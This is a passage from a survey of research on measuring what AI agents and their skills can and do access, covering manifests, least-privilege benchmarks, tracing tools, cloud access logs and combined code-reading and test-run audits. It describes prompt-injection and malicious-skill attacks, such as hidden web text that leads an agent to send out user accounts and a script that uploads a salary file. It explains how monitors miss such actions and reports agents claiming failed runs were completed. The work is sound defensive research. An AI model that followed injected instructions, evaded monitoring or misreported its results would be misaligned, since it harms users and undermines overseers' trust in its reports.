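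To test whether the vocabulary was large enough, two of the researchers read 1,260 skills from a public marketplace and recorded every object that a skill told the agent to act on. They could match all but one of the 1,408 mentions to the vocabulary, a coverage of 99.93%. This figure excludes 476 skills, 38% of the sample, whose text contained no explicit instruction to act on a resource. An agent that follows such a skill may still read files or use the network, since the model chooses how to carry out the task. The categories are also very broad. Categories such as "file", "web" and "process" cover most of what people do with computers, but they don't distinguish a skill that reads one spreadsheet from a skill that reads them all. The manifest can add limits, such as restricting access to a particular folder, but someone who knows what the skill needs has to supply them.

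Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard with three agents and 50 skills that contained inserted attack instructions. SkillGuard reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 35.3% to 20.7% when the instructions looked like part of the work, and from 36.7% to 18.0% when they were blatant. Two researchers wrote the manifests by hand from the clean versions of the skills, and could run a skill if its text was unclear. Ordinary developers may take less care, and malicious ones can declare whatever permissions their attack needs. Even an accurate manifest would allow an attack that used only the permissions the skill needs for its real work.

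Agent Skills, the existing format for skills, has a field called `allowed-tools` that lists tools that are "pre-approved to run". A typical entry approves reading files and any command that starts with `git`, a program for managing code. Unlike an Android manifest, the field sets no limit, so the agent can still use unlisted tools, subject to the usual approval. If the weekly-summary skill listed only the two mail tools, the office assistant could still use its command line.

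A list of allowed tools may have little effect. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a series of checks, one of which consults such a list, supplied by the application's developer. In one mode, Claude Code approves nearly every call before checking the list. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that support for the skill field also varies. Claude Code takes the field into account, while Anthropic's kit for building other agents ignores it.

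An analyst who treated `allowed-tools` as an upper limit would underestimate what the agent can do, especially when the field is empty. A long list is a sign of weaker oversight, because the agent can do more without a person seeing it first, but it is almost no guide to the full range of actions the agent can take.

### Writing down what a task needs

Static analysis can measure over-privilege before deployment only if someone can specify in advance what access the task needs. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can specify this. Its benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 realistic command-line tasks. The model receives the instruction and the environment, and must write a policy listing which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for every task. Automatic checks determine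 whether an agent restricted by the policy can finish the task, and whether an attack on the agent succeeds.

The leading models often left out permissions that the task required and, in the same policies, granted access that it did not need, so a general instruction to be stricter or more generous would not have solved the problem. More time to reason did not solve it either, but made each model more consistent in its own kind of error. Some models reliably wrote broad policies that exposed sensitive files, and others wrote tight ones that broke the task.

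Yan and colleagues suspected that the models were trying to find every necessary permission and reject every unnecessary one at the same time, so they split the work into two steps. The model first imagines carrying out the task and lists everything it might need, then questions each entry. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and it reduced successful attacks for every model tested.

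Some requests do not contain enough information to set exact permissions. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a system that authorises exact operations, down to the recipient and amount of a payment. Its benchmark, also called AuthBench, includes tasks that give these details only indirectly, along with rewritten versions that state them. The system authorises the calls for the rewritten versions and blocks those for the originals. The office assistant's weekly summary task is vague in the same way, because its user asks it to mail "the team", and someone has to look up who is on the team before any policy can list the permitted addresses.

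A task may also have no single smallest set of sufficient permissions. For example, an agent could find the time of a meeting by reading either the user's calendar or the invitation in the user's mail. Either permission is enough, and neither includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found this in about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, and in 3.2% of Google tasks. The alternatives always allowed different operations, so the choice affects what else the agent could do. Official risk levels often don't settle the choice. Microsoft gives the same level to a set of permissions that opens 355 endpoints (addresses to which a program can send requests) and a set that opens 11.

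Skills may help with the simpler cases, because they describe how to do a job step by step. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) uses skills to train agents that delegate parts of a task to subagents and decide which tools and files each subagent gets. The paper argues that records of successful runs are poor training material for this, because a subagent might open five files when it needed only one, and the record wouldn't show which one.

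In this method, a language model reads a skill and invents a concrete task and a procedure that lists the tools and files for each step. An agent follows the procedure, delegates some of the steps, and gives each subagent access to what its step requires. A language model that does not see the procedure then judges whether the run completed the task and stayed within the permissions. Of 4,413 runs, 2,871 passed. The researchers deleted the procedures and trained smaller models on these runs, so that the models would have to infer the right permissions from the task alone.

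They tested the models on ClawArena-Team, a benchmark for managing subagents. The larger of the two models, with 35 billion parameters, improved as follows:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of tool permissions | 59.9% | 73.3% |
| Precision of file permissions | 35.4% | 59.5% |
| Tasks completed | 45.0% | 56.6% |

In one task, a subagent had to compare two satellite images. The untrained model gave it the whole image folder and three tools for reading and searching. The trained model gave it the two images, a file describing them, and one tool for reading. A model trained on runs with the permission decisions removed had lower precision than the untrained model for both tools and files, so examples of delegation alone were not enough.

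Even after training, the precision of file permissions was only 59.5%, so much of the access granted was unnecessary. Precision also does not measure permissions that the model wrongly withheld, though these would tend to reduce the number of completed tasks. The method treats the skill as a reliable guide to what the job requires, so if a skill specifies too much access, a model trained on it could learn to grant the excess.

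*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the rule files that coding agents read when they start work on a project request permissions the task doesn't need. A language model first translates the rules into a list of permissions. To find out which ones the task needs, Aletheia has to run the agent, so it removes one permission at a time and runs the same task with and without it. It detected all 314 attacks in the test set and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless rule files.

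## Recording what agents actually do

Shi and colleagues had to run the agent to find out which permissions a task needed, because an agent works out how to do a task only as it goes along. This is also the argument for measuring exposure from behaviour. Two office assistants with identical tools and credentials could prepare the weekly summary very differently. One might search the mailbox only for the project's name, while the other reads every message of the week in case it misses something. Static analysis gives the same result for both, so distinguishing them requires a trace of each run.

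Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) say in *AgentSight* that a static analyser cannot determine what an agent will do. In their example, an instruction to find and fix a bug in a login module might lead the agent to read files, compile code and run tests, but nobody can tell from the agent's program which of these it will do. This objection does not apply to working out what an agent could do.

### Same permissions, different behaviour

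*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* supplies a way to compare runs. The 2026 paper writes a trace as a sequence of calls

τ = (c₁, c₂, …, c_k), where cᵢ = (nameᵢ, aᵢ),

followed by the agent's final reply. Each call has a tool name and a set of arguments, aᵢ. Two runs of the weekly summary might both consist of a search followed by a sent message, so their tool names match exactly. If the first run mails the team and the second also copies in a client, the arguments differ, and so does the potential harm.

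Agents vary in what they do even when given the same input. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models repeatedly on identical inputs and counted the distinct action sequences for each task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.3 and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 4.2. *GraphACM* (2026) points out that exact matching treats two sequences as different even if one only has an extra step, so these counts may exaggerate the variation.

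Phone apps offer clearer evidence that permissions do not determine behaviour. In *TaintDroid*, Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2010) modified Android to track private data through running apps. Their system labels data at its source, such as the location service or the address book. The label spreads to anything an app computes from that data, and it stays attached when the data is sent to another app or saved to a file. When labelled data leaves through the network, TaintDroid logs the type of data, the app and the destination.

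The researchers randomly picked 30 popular apps that requested internet access together with location, camera or microphone access. They operated the apps by hand for slightly over 100 minutes in total. TaintDroid flagged 105 of the 1,130 connections, and the researchers judged 37 of these clearly legitimate, such as requests for a map of the user's surroundings. The other 68 came from 20 apps. Fifteen apps sent the user's location to advertising servers, sometimes when no advertisement was on the screen, while three others sent it only when the user asked for local content. A manifest would show both groups requesting location and internet access. The researchers repeated the study in 2012 and found potential misuse in a similar fraction of apps, according to the later journal version of *TaintDroid*.

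An app can evade the labels by checking each digit of a phone number and, when it finds a 7, writing a new 7. Labels spread only when the app copies labeled data or computes with it, so the new digit has no label. Enck and colleagues suggest that static analysis of the code might catch this.

They also operated the apps themselves, for three or four minutes each. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) recorded ordinary use instead in *Android Permissions Remystified*. They gave 36 people modified phones for a week and logged each time an app used a permission, along with what was on the screen. To save space, the phones logged only a tenth of the requests from the most active apps after a certain point. The total came to 27 million requests, or more than 100,000 per person per day. Apps made 60% of them while the screen was off, and 75% when the user had no sign that the app was running.

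Most of these requests were harmless. The permission that unseen apps used most often only reveals whether the phone has a network connection. Even requests that used sensitive permissions often exposed nothing. The average phone logged 10,960 location requests a day, of which 4,639 gave an app location data. The rest were for information such as whether Wi-Fi was on. Counting permission use would therefore have made access to people's locations look more than twice as frequent as it was.

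At the end of the week, Wijesekera and colleagues showed the participants screenshots from moments when an app had used a sensitive permission. The participants would have blocked 149 of 423 requests, or 35%. In about half of those 149 cases, they thought the app did not need the data to function. Their answers depended on what they had been doing at the time, which a list of permissions does not include.

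### One command, three records

An analyst can record an agent's actions in the application that runs the model, in the tool server, and in the operating system. Suppose the office assistant's user asks it to pack the week's notes into one file. The assistant has installed a skill with a script for this, `pack.sh`. The model calls the `run_command` tool, and an MCP server on the laptop runs the script. The script packs the notes, but it also adds the salary file and uploads a copy to a stranger's server.

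| Level | What the record contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The model's tool call | The user's request, the skill's instructions, and a call to `run_command` with the argument `sh pack.sh notes` | What the script did |
| The tool server's log | The time, the command received, the output "Packed 12 files", and a code meaning that no error occurred | The user's request, and the programs that the script started |
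| The operating system's events | A shell starting two programs, one of which reads twelve notes and `salaries.xlsx` while the other connects to an outside address | The reason for these events, and the content of the encrypted upload |

The first two records look like a successful run. The third shows the theft, but only to someone who knows that the user asked for notes and not salaries. To anyone else, it could equally be a record of a routine backup. Zheng and colleagues argue that a single shell command escapes a monitor inside the application, and that a monitor of system events cannot distinguish an agent writing an analysis script from a compromised agent writing a malicious one.

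The server's log adds little in this example because the server runs on the laptop, but it matters more when the server is remote. If the assistant deletes a message through a remote mail server, the laptop's operating system records only an encrypted connection. The application records the model's request and any reply. The server's log can show which message was deleted and include calls from other agents that use the same server. But the server's developer decides what goes into the log, and a careless or dishonest developer can leave things out.

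### Joining the records

Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight to connect the model's messages with system events. It uses eBPF, a Linux kernel feature that lets an observer attach small programs to system events. One program reads the model's messages where the encryption software handles them in plain text. Others record when a process starts, opens a file or connects to the network.

AgentSight then matches events to messages in three ways. It tracks which process started which, so a program started by a script still counts as the agent's. It looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply. It also looks for file names, web addresses or commands that appear in both the reply and the event. A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

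In one test, a coding agent was asked to download and build a program. Hidden text on a web page linked from the program's instructions led the agent to send the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server as a supposed build step. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal. Recording slowed three coding tasks by an average of 2.9%. The evaluation consists of individual cases, so it doesn't measure how often AgentSight misses attacks or raises false alarms.

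The family tree fails if the agent leaves something for an unrelated program to run later. For instance, an agent could write a script into a folder that the system's scheduler checks every night. The scheduler would start the script hours later, and the process would not descend from the agent. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with labels, much as TaintDroid did for private data. It gives each exchange between the agent and the model a label, which passes to the resulting processes, files and connections. When another program picks up a labelled file, the analyst can trace that program's resulting actions back to the original exchange. The average slowdown is below 8%.

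### When the recorded call is not what ran

The three records can also differ on the command itself. A command passes through several programs between the model and its destination, and each may interpret quotation marks, backslashes and line breaks differently. If one drops the quotation marks, a command to delete the folder `"old notes"` can become a command to delete two other items, `old` and `notes`.

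In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often a command's meaning changes before it reaches the program that receives it. They collected 47,828 shell commands that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had run on Windows for six developers at one company. To avoid running the commands again, they replaced the receiving program with one that only reported the text it received. Because two different texts can mean the same thing, they then used the original program's rules to decide whether the meaning had changed.

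The analysis focused on 11,982 commands with features that made a change possible, such as code, escape sequences or long text. Of these, 1,199 (10%) changed, or 2.5% of all commands. For Claude Code's Bash tool, the rate within the group was 12%. One common change merged pairs of backslashes, and in 81% of those cases the wrong action ran without a reported error. The problem is much smaller on Linux, where none of 161,214 Codex commands from an outside developer changed.

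MCP servers cause similar changes. Yang and colleagues sent test inputs to 22 servers, and ten of the servers altered at least one input. On Windows, a file-handling server given the name `a:b` wrote to a hidden part of the file `a` and reported success.

An analyst who sees only the model's calls will therefore sometimes record an action that never happened and miss the one that did. The agent's own account is even less reliable. On tasks that Yang and colleagues designed to trigger such changes, agents described 665 of 949 failed runs as completed.

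### Last-accessed data in cloud accounts

When an agent works in a cloud account, the provider keeps the server's log. AWS treats its log, CloudTrail, as the authoritative record of which requests succeeded and which were denied. AWS also offers a shorter summary, called last-accessed information, which lists the services that each user's or role's attached policies allow and the date of the latest attempt to use each service.

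This summary lets an administrator find unused permissions by subtraction. If G is the set of granted permissions and O(w) is the set used in the last w days, the unused permissions are

U(w) = G \ O(w),

meaning everything in G that is not in O(w). A longer window can only add to O(w), so it can only shrink U(w). Suppose that an agent closes the company's accounts every January. In June, its permission to do so is unused over the last 90 days but not over the last 400.

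Access Analyzer's report on unused access automates this subtraction across an organisation. The administrator chooses a window, and the service reports the roles, passwords, access keys and permissions that nobody has used within it. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer simplifies inspection of unused access in your organization* shows a role with 148 unused actions on a database service it had not used for 200 days. The same post recommends filtering out findings about a role reserved for disaster recovery, since an administrator expects it to sit idle.

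The observation window can be shorter than it appears. AWS keeps at least 400 days of data about whole services in most regions, but it began tracking individual actions in April 2020 for its file storage service, April 2021 for three other services, and May 2023 for the rest. An action that nobody has used since tracking began appears as "Not accessed in the tracking period". When AWS introduced the 2021 tracking, that label covered only 12 days.

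The level of detail also varies by service. Access Analyzer can report any AWS service as unused, but at launch it could report individual unused actions for only 200 services, about half of the total. For the others, using one action makes the whole service count as used. If an agent lists its databases once a week, a service-level report won't show that it has never used its permission to delete them.

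Even for services it reports on in more detail, AWS tracks only management actions, such as creating or deleting a resource, and not individual actions on the data inside. Whether an agent read one customer file or a million, the summary would show only the date it last used the storage service. AWS also does not track `iam:PassRole`, the permission to hand a role to a service, which can matter a great deal to an analyst looking for indirect routes to access.

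The service data includes denied attempts, so a last-access date does not prove that the agent could do what it tried. In an AWS example, a user with read-only access tries and fails to delete a storage folder, and the attempt still appears as the latest access. The list also reflects current permissions, so a service disappears from it if the administrator withdraws access, even if the agent used that service heavily the week before. It counts only permissions from policies attached to the user or role, and omits access that a resource's own policy provides.

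### Anthropic's million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the largest published record of agents' actions across many organisations. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other developers use to access its Claude models. Privacy rules prevented its staff from reading the calls, so Claude classified each one using the instructions and conversation that came before it.

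Claude gave each call two scores from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant that nothing would follow if the action went wrong, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent appeared to be following explicit instructions, and a high one that it was acting independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. These are some of the groups with the highest risk or autonomy:

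| Actions | Mean risk | Mean autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding backdoors that steal access keys, disguised as ordinary features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Installing fixes on live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

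Most calls were low-risk, and nearly half were for software engineering. Claude classified 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. It classified 73% as having some human involvement and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls in the sample, as irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Humans were involved in 67% of calls for the most complex goals, compared with 87% for the simplest.

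The figure for human involvement is an upper bound. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. However, a customer's staff might review an agent's work later, which Anthropic's data would not show. The risk and autonomy scores have no fixed criteria for each level, so Anthropic recommends using them to compare actions, not as absolute measurements. An average score can also hide a few dangerous actions in a mostly harmless group.

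Some of the riskiest actions recorded may not have been real. Anthropic could not tell whether a trade was executed or simulated, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. The study also covers only one company's models, from late 2025 to early 2026. It leaves out groups of actions that too few customers performed, so unusual uses, which might include some of the most dangerous, are the most likely to be missing.

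For measuring exposure, the most serious limitation is that Anthropic could not link separate API requests into sessions. It could score individual calls, such as reading a file or sending a message, but could not reconstruct how they combined over a longer task. The sample is also drawn from calls rather than agents, so a coding agent that edits files 300 times has 300 chances of appearing in it, while an agent that makes one large payment has one. The share of agents that do something irreversible could therefore be much higher than 0.8%.

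Anthropic could follow whole sessions in its own product, Claude Code, where behaviour varied with the user's experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the rate was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work between one user message and the next) compared with 5% for new users. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, although the median remained at about 45 seconds. Anthropic concludes that an agent's autonomy in practice depends on the model, the user and the product together, so tests before release cannot fully describe it.

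### Records that outsiders can examine

Since then, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Stanford, has provided a record that others can check. It contains almost 18,000 sessions with eight coding agents, including 2 million tool calls, and about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. The sessions come from developers who chose to log their work in public code projects. Each one includes the user's messages, the agent's calls and the results, so an analyst can follow a sequence of actions from start to finish, which Anthropic could not do with its API data. The sample has its own bias, because developers who agree to publish their sessions may avoid giving the agent confidential data or risky work.

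More than 45% of the calls in SWE-chat are shell commands, and most of those handle files or manage code versions. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) found a similar proportion, 47%, among 5,816 tool calls from workshops in which biologists used Claude Code to curate scientific databases. Those commands fetched research papers, ran analysis scripts and operated a specialised database program.

In both records, nearly half the actions are logged under a single general-purpose tool. Counting calls by tool would give the biologists and the programmers similar profiles, even though their agents did different work. An analyst has to read the commands, and sometimes the system events behind them, to find out what the agents did. Sessions can also involve more than one source of actions. In SWE-chat, Claude Code passed work to a subagent in 48% of its sessions and used a skill in 28%.

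Comparing such records requires a common vocabulary, which Android and AWS have in their lists of permissions. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) proposes one for traces, with 10 main kinds of action, 46 subtypes and 120 detailed categories, and provides a program that applies it automatically. The vocabulary is based partly on 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in recent papers. It covers planning and reasoning as well as actions such as running code, so an analyst measuring exposure would need only part of it. The category "executing code" would still include both a harmless calculation and the theft of the salary file.

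## Combining code reading with test runs

A trace in which an action appears only as "executing code" is more useful to an analyst who can also read the code. For the office assistant's packing script, the code shows where the upload goes and whether it happens every time. The trace shows that it has happened and which files it took. A mismatch between the two methods is also informative, because each kind has its own likely causes:

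| | Seen in a run | Not seen in any run |
|---|---|---|
| Found by reading | The agent can do it and has done it | The action is impossible, untested, or waiting for some condition |
| Not found by reading | The analysis missed something, or the action came from outside the code it covered | No evidence either way |

The assistant's request to the payroll mailbox and its message to an outside address both belong in the top right cell, but only the request would succeed in a test run. An analyst who merges the results of code reading and test runs into a single list of actions can no longer tell which actions to test, so there is a good case for reporting how the two sets of results differ as well as collecting both.

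Using both methods also helps because one of them often fails. In *MCP-SandboxScan*, Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried to audit 100 code repositories for MCP servers. Their scanner completed a test run for only 35, but it recovered tool descriptions from 71. These covered 1,127 tools, 886 of which declared a security-sensitive ability. The researchers also planted recognisable data in files, settings and tool inputs. They could rerun 33 of the 35 servers with inputs designed for each tool, and in 12 cases planted data appeared in output that a model would read. The scanner keeps declared abilities separate from observed data flows and does not treat a missing flow as proof that none exists.

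Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, tested how much each kind of evidence adds. They gave the same system of language models different evidence about 140 skills, 80 of them malicious, and had it pick out the malicious ones:

| Evidence | Malicious skills found (of 80) | Benign skills wrongly flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's content | 54 | 21 |
| Content and static findings | 28 | 3 |
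| Content and test runs | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

Test runs helped most, while static findings alone made the system far too reluctant to flag anything. But the first row is also a form of reading, and the static findings were only matches with general-purpose rules for spotting suspicious code. The system used Qwen models, but Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the test runs, read each skill, skipped dangerous steps and recorded what it had skipped. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having a second, probably stronger model read the skill.

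### Removing an action and repeating the task

Sorting skills into malicious and benign misses those that do their job but also do more than the user asked. Wu and colleagues built SkillScope to find such skills. One example is a skill called deep-work, which records periods of focused work and draws a graph of them. If a user asks for a graph of the past seven days, the agent only has to read the local records and draw it. But the skill also includes instructions for the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram, and to collect the computer's network settings and command history to be sent.

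Wu and colleagues define over-privilege relative to a task. For an action a and a user's request p,

OverPriv(a, p) = Sensitive(a) ∧ (¬Auth(a, p) ∨ Unnec(a, p)),

where ∨ means "or". An action is sensitive if it reads private data, sends data out, runs a command or makes a lasting change. Auth(a, p) is true if the request gives the agent authority for the action, including its data source, destination and side effects. Unnec(a, p) is true if the agent can still complete the task without the action. That requires the run without it to keep the steps and side effects that the request calls for, and to achieve the user's goal.

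This definition is strict. If a skill backs up a file before editing it, the backup counts as over-privileged unless the user asked for one, because the edit succeeds without it. Judging actions one at a time can also mislead. If an agent reads both the calendar and the invitation to find the time of a meeting, it could skip either one and still finish the task. Both steps could therefore count as unnecessary, although the agent needs one of them.

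SkillScope applies the definition in four steps. Suppose the office assistant's weekly-summary skill includes a script that sends a copy of each summary to the skill's developer.

SkillScope first builds a graph of the skill's actions. The written instructions contain the steps of finding the messages, summarizing them and mailing the team, and the script contains the step of sending the copy. Links in the graph show the order of the actions, the conditions on them, the data that passes between them, and the points where an instruction starts a script. A language model helps extract actions from the instructions, and a parser extracts them from the code. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly combines instructions and code by translating the instructions into program statements. An instruction to read a private key and upload it becomes two statements,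 with the output of the first as the input of the second. The analysis can then follow the key even if the upload happens in a separate script.

Next, a language model compares each action with the skill's stated purpose and flags suspicious ones. It flags sending a copy to the developer because that is not part of preparing a summary for the team. This step is meant to miss few over-privileged actions, even if it raises some false alarms. In a hand-labelled test set, it flagged 281 of 289 over-privileged actions, along with 129 acceptable ones.

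SkillScope then generates user tasks. For each path through the graph that reaches a suspect action, a language model writes a request that should lead the agent along that path, such as "Summarise this week's messages about the project and mail the team". If the task needs a file or a code repository, SkillScope creates a small one. In the test set, these tasks triggered the intended actions for 249 of 261 paths.

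Finally, it runs each task twice, once with the skill unchanged and once without the suspect action. To remove the action, it deletes the unwanted instruction or makes the relevant function in a script return immediately. A language model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still did what the user wanted. In the example, the team still gets its summary, so sending the copy was unnecessary. If the user had asked the assistant to share the summary with the developer, the second run would have failed.

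Tested on 200 labelled skills, SkillScope found 95 of the 100 that were over-privileged and wrongly flagged six of the others. When Wu and colleagues replaced the runs with a model's judgement of whether each action was necessary, it found 82 and wrongly flagged 25. When they kept the runs but wrote the tasks from the skill's description instead of the graph, it found only 76. The runs therefore corrected many mistakes made in reading, and they worked better when the tasks came from a close reading of the skill.

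Wu and colleagues also applied SkillScope to 68,312 skills from two public marketplaces. It found suspect actions in 8,328 skills and confirmed over-privilege in 6,590, or 9.6% of the total. In 5,092 of the confirmed skills, the excess came only from the written instructions, so an analysis limited to scripts would have missed it. The other 1,738 suspect skills may still be over-privileged, since SkillScope tested them only on tasks it had generated. Of the 16,743 tasks, 7,033 led to an over-privileged action, but all the tasks were designed to reach suspect actions, so this rate is poor evidence of how often ordinary requests do so.

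Reviewers checked 300 of the confirmed skills and agreed with about 94% of the results. They worked from evidence that SkillScope had assembled and did not check the skills it had cleared. SkillScope identified only 77,190 unique actions in the survey, about one per skill, compared with more than ten per skill in the labelled set. Unless it counted identical actions in different skills only once, it had far fewer actions per skill to examine in the survey, and its accuracy there may have been lower.

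SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that it performs an excessive action only when the request calls for it. In the test set, this reduced cases of over-privileged action from 472 to 54, and the agent could still complete all 249 legitimate tasks. When Wu and colleagues deleted the actions instead, the agent could complete only 144. Many actions that were excessive for one task were therefore needed for another, and a fixed list of permissions for each skill would not capture this difference.

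### Reading and running 6,309 skills

SkillScope runs only the skills that look suspicious on reading, so its survey cannot show what reading misses. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran nearly all of the 6,309 skills they took from the marketplaces skillsmp and ClawHub, a sample that left out the most popular and the unused skills. A Claude model read every file in each skill, listed its capabilities, and looked separately for signs of malicious intent and of risk. A skill can be risky without being malicious if the access it uses could cause serious harm.

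An agent then ran all but three of the skills, most of them only once, in a sandbox, an environment isolated from real systems. For most runs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview assessed the trace. Reading the skills revealed at least one elevated capability in 4,431 of them, or 70%. The test runs gave a different picture:

| Capability | Skills that showed it on reading | Skills that used it when run |
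|---|---|---|
| Running shell commands | 50% | 8% |
| Writing files | 31% | 41% |
| Contacting the network | 31% | 5% |
| Using credentials | 13% | 5% |

Half the skills could run shell commands, but only 518, about one in twelve, appear in the records as using a shell. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a single run exercises only a small part of a skill's code. That is plausible, but the figure of 518 is doubtful. In control runs for a few skills, the agent worked without the skill and still used a shell and read environment variables every time. The study also lists exactly 518 skills as using a shell, 518 as reading environment variables and 518 as in the group that the larger of two Claude models read. The count may therefore reflect how the researchers tested that group. It also appears too low, because programs for handling files and text ran for 1,819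 skills, and agents usually start such programs from a shell.

File writing appeared for more skills in the test runs than in the code reading. The agent probably wrote some of those files on its own initiative, for example to save its results. To remove such habits from the data, Pandey and colleagues discarded any tool or program that appeared for at least half the skills, but file writing appeared for only 41%, so it stayed in. Without a control run for each skill, there is no way to tell which files the agent wrote because of the skill.

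### Malice and exposure

Pandey and colleagues gave each skill a threat verdict and an exposure score from 0 to 10. The exposure score depends on how far the skill's capabilities reach and on features that can extend their effects, such as autonomy and memory. The table compares the verdicts with the resulting exposure levels:

| Exposure level | Benign verdict | Suspicious verdict | Malicious verdict | All skills |
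|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,658 | 0 | 0 | 3,658 |
| Medium | 1,007 | 23 | 0 | 1,030 |
| High | 745 | 75 | 52 | 872 |
| Critical | 561 | 34 | 154 | 749 |
| All levels | 5,971 | 132 | 206 | 6,309 |

Of the 1,621 skills with high or critical exposure, 1,306 had a benign verdict. A marketplace that screened only for malice would therefore approve four fifths of its most exposed skills. To check for missed attacks, reviewers read 140 randomly chosen benign skills in full and found none malicious. With 95% confidence, less than about 2.1% of the skills judged benign are malicious. That could still be as many as 125 skills, compared with the 338 that the scanner flagged, but it would account for only a small part of the 1,306.

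No suspicious or malicious skill had low exposure. This is weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because the same model usually assessed both malice and risk, and a model that labels a skill malicious may also be more likely to rate its exposure highly.

The ranking of the marketplaces also depends on the measure. ClawHub had a larger share of risky skills than skillsmp (65.6% compared with 39.0%) but a smaller share with signs of a threat (3.6% compared with 6.6%). Skills that contain only written advice often score zero for exposure, so a marketplace with fewer of them will look riskier whatever its review policy. On both marketplaces, popular skills were somewhat more likely to be risky, probably because they do more.

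The number of capabilities is a poor guide to exposure. At least 1,250 skills had an elevated capability and an exposure score of zero. Pandey and colleagues recommend that marketplaces look for dangerous combinations of capabilities instead. They found 397 skills that could use credentials and contact the network, and 628 with all three parts of the lethal trifecta, few enough to review by hand.

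### Why reading and running disagree

Reading and running mostly flagged different skills:

| Flagged by | Malicious intent | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 11 | 978 |
| Reading only | 292 | 1,653 |
| Running only | 33 | 708 |
| Either | 336 | 3,339 |

Reading the code flagged 2,631 skills for risk, and running the skills flagged 1,686. If the two sets of flags were unrelated, about 703 skills would appear in both. The actual overlap was 978, only 39% more. Fleiss's kappa, the measure of agreement used for AutoGen's autonomy scores, would be about 0.17. An analyst who used only one method would have missed hundreds of skills that the other flagged.

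Pandey and colleagues argue that the methods detect different things. Code reading flagged 703 skills for using unvetted third-party components, while test runs flagged one. This makes sense because a skill's files name the components it depends on, but a short run may never load them. Of the 2,871 skills with dependencies, 2,830 had at least one without a fixed version, so their behaviour could change after the test even if the skills themselves did not. Code reading also found 776 skills that extended the agent's authority beyond the task, compared with 182 found by test runs.

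Test runs flagged more skills than code reading did, both for problems that spread from one component to others (730 compared with 526) and for moving sensitive data across a security boundary (1,066 compared with 809). But most of those 809 skills were flagged only because they had the lethal trifecta, which makes a leak possible, whereas test runs could show data moving.

Some of the disagreement may come from using different models. Claude read the code and Gemini assessed most of the runs, so the comparison is also between two models with different standards. The models described the problems in their own words, and the researchers sorted these descriptions into categories by keyword. Pandey and colleagues correctly say that random errors would not make reading find more of some problems and running find more of others, but differences in how the models describe problems could. To separate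 these effects, researchers would need to have the same model assess both kinds of evidence and repeat each assessment to measure how often the result changes.

When Pandey and colleagues scanned 89 skills again, 84% of the threat verdicts stayed the same. Most of the changes involved skills that were already suspect, but two benign skills were flagged the second time. There is no similar figure for the risk flags, which required only one finding of any severity.

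Both methods missed some skills with a setup script that permanently changes the agent's configuration. None of the skills' instructions mentioned the script, so the agent never ran it in the sandbox, and the static analysis had no check for such scripts.

### Declarations compared with capabilities

Pandey and colleagues also compared each skill's capabilities with its `allowed-tools` field, which lists tools the agent may use without asking. Of the 6,061 skills whose header the scanner could read, 770 had filled in the field:

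| Declaration | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the capabilities found | 166 | 22% |
| Understated them only | 300 | 39% |
| Overstated them only | 147 | 19% |
| Understated some and overstated others | 157 | 20% |

In total, 457 skills listed too few tools and 304 listed too many. In the Stowaway study of Android apps, the usual error was requesting too many permissions. The difference makes sense because Android blocks an app from using a permission it did not request, whereas a skill can use tools that its author did not list. An author may also leave a tool out deliberately so that the agent asks before using it. The 304 skills that listed too many tools affect security more directly because they remove approval requests for tools they do not need.

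Authors most often left out shell commands and network access, and most often listed file reading when the skill didn't need it. Authors on ClawHub filled in the field more often than those on skillsmp, but 88% of their declarations understated what the skill could do, compared with 31% on skillsmp. The comparison covers five kinds of capability and excludes access to credentials and environment variables, which authors cannot declare in the field.

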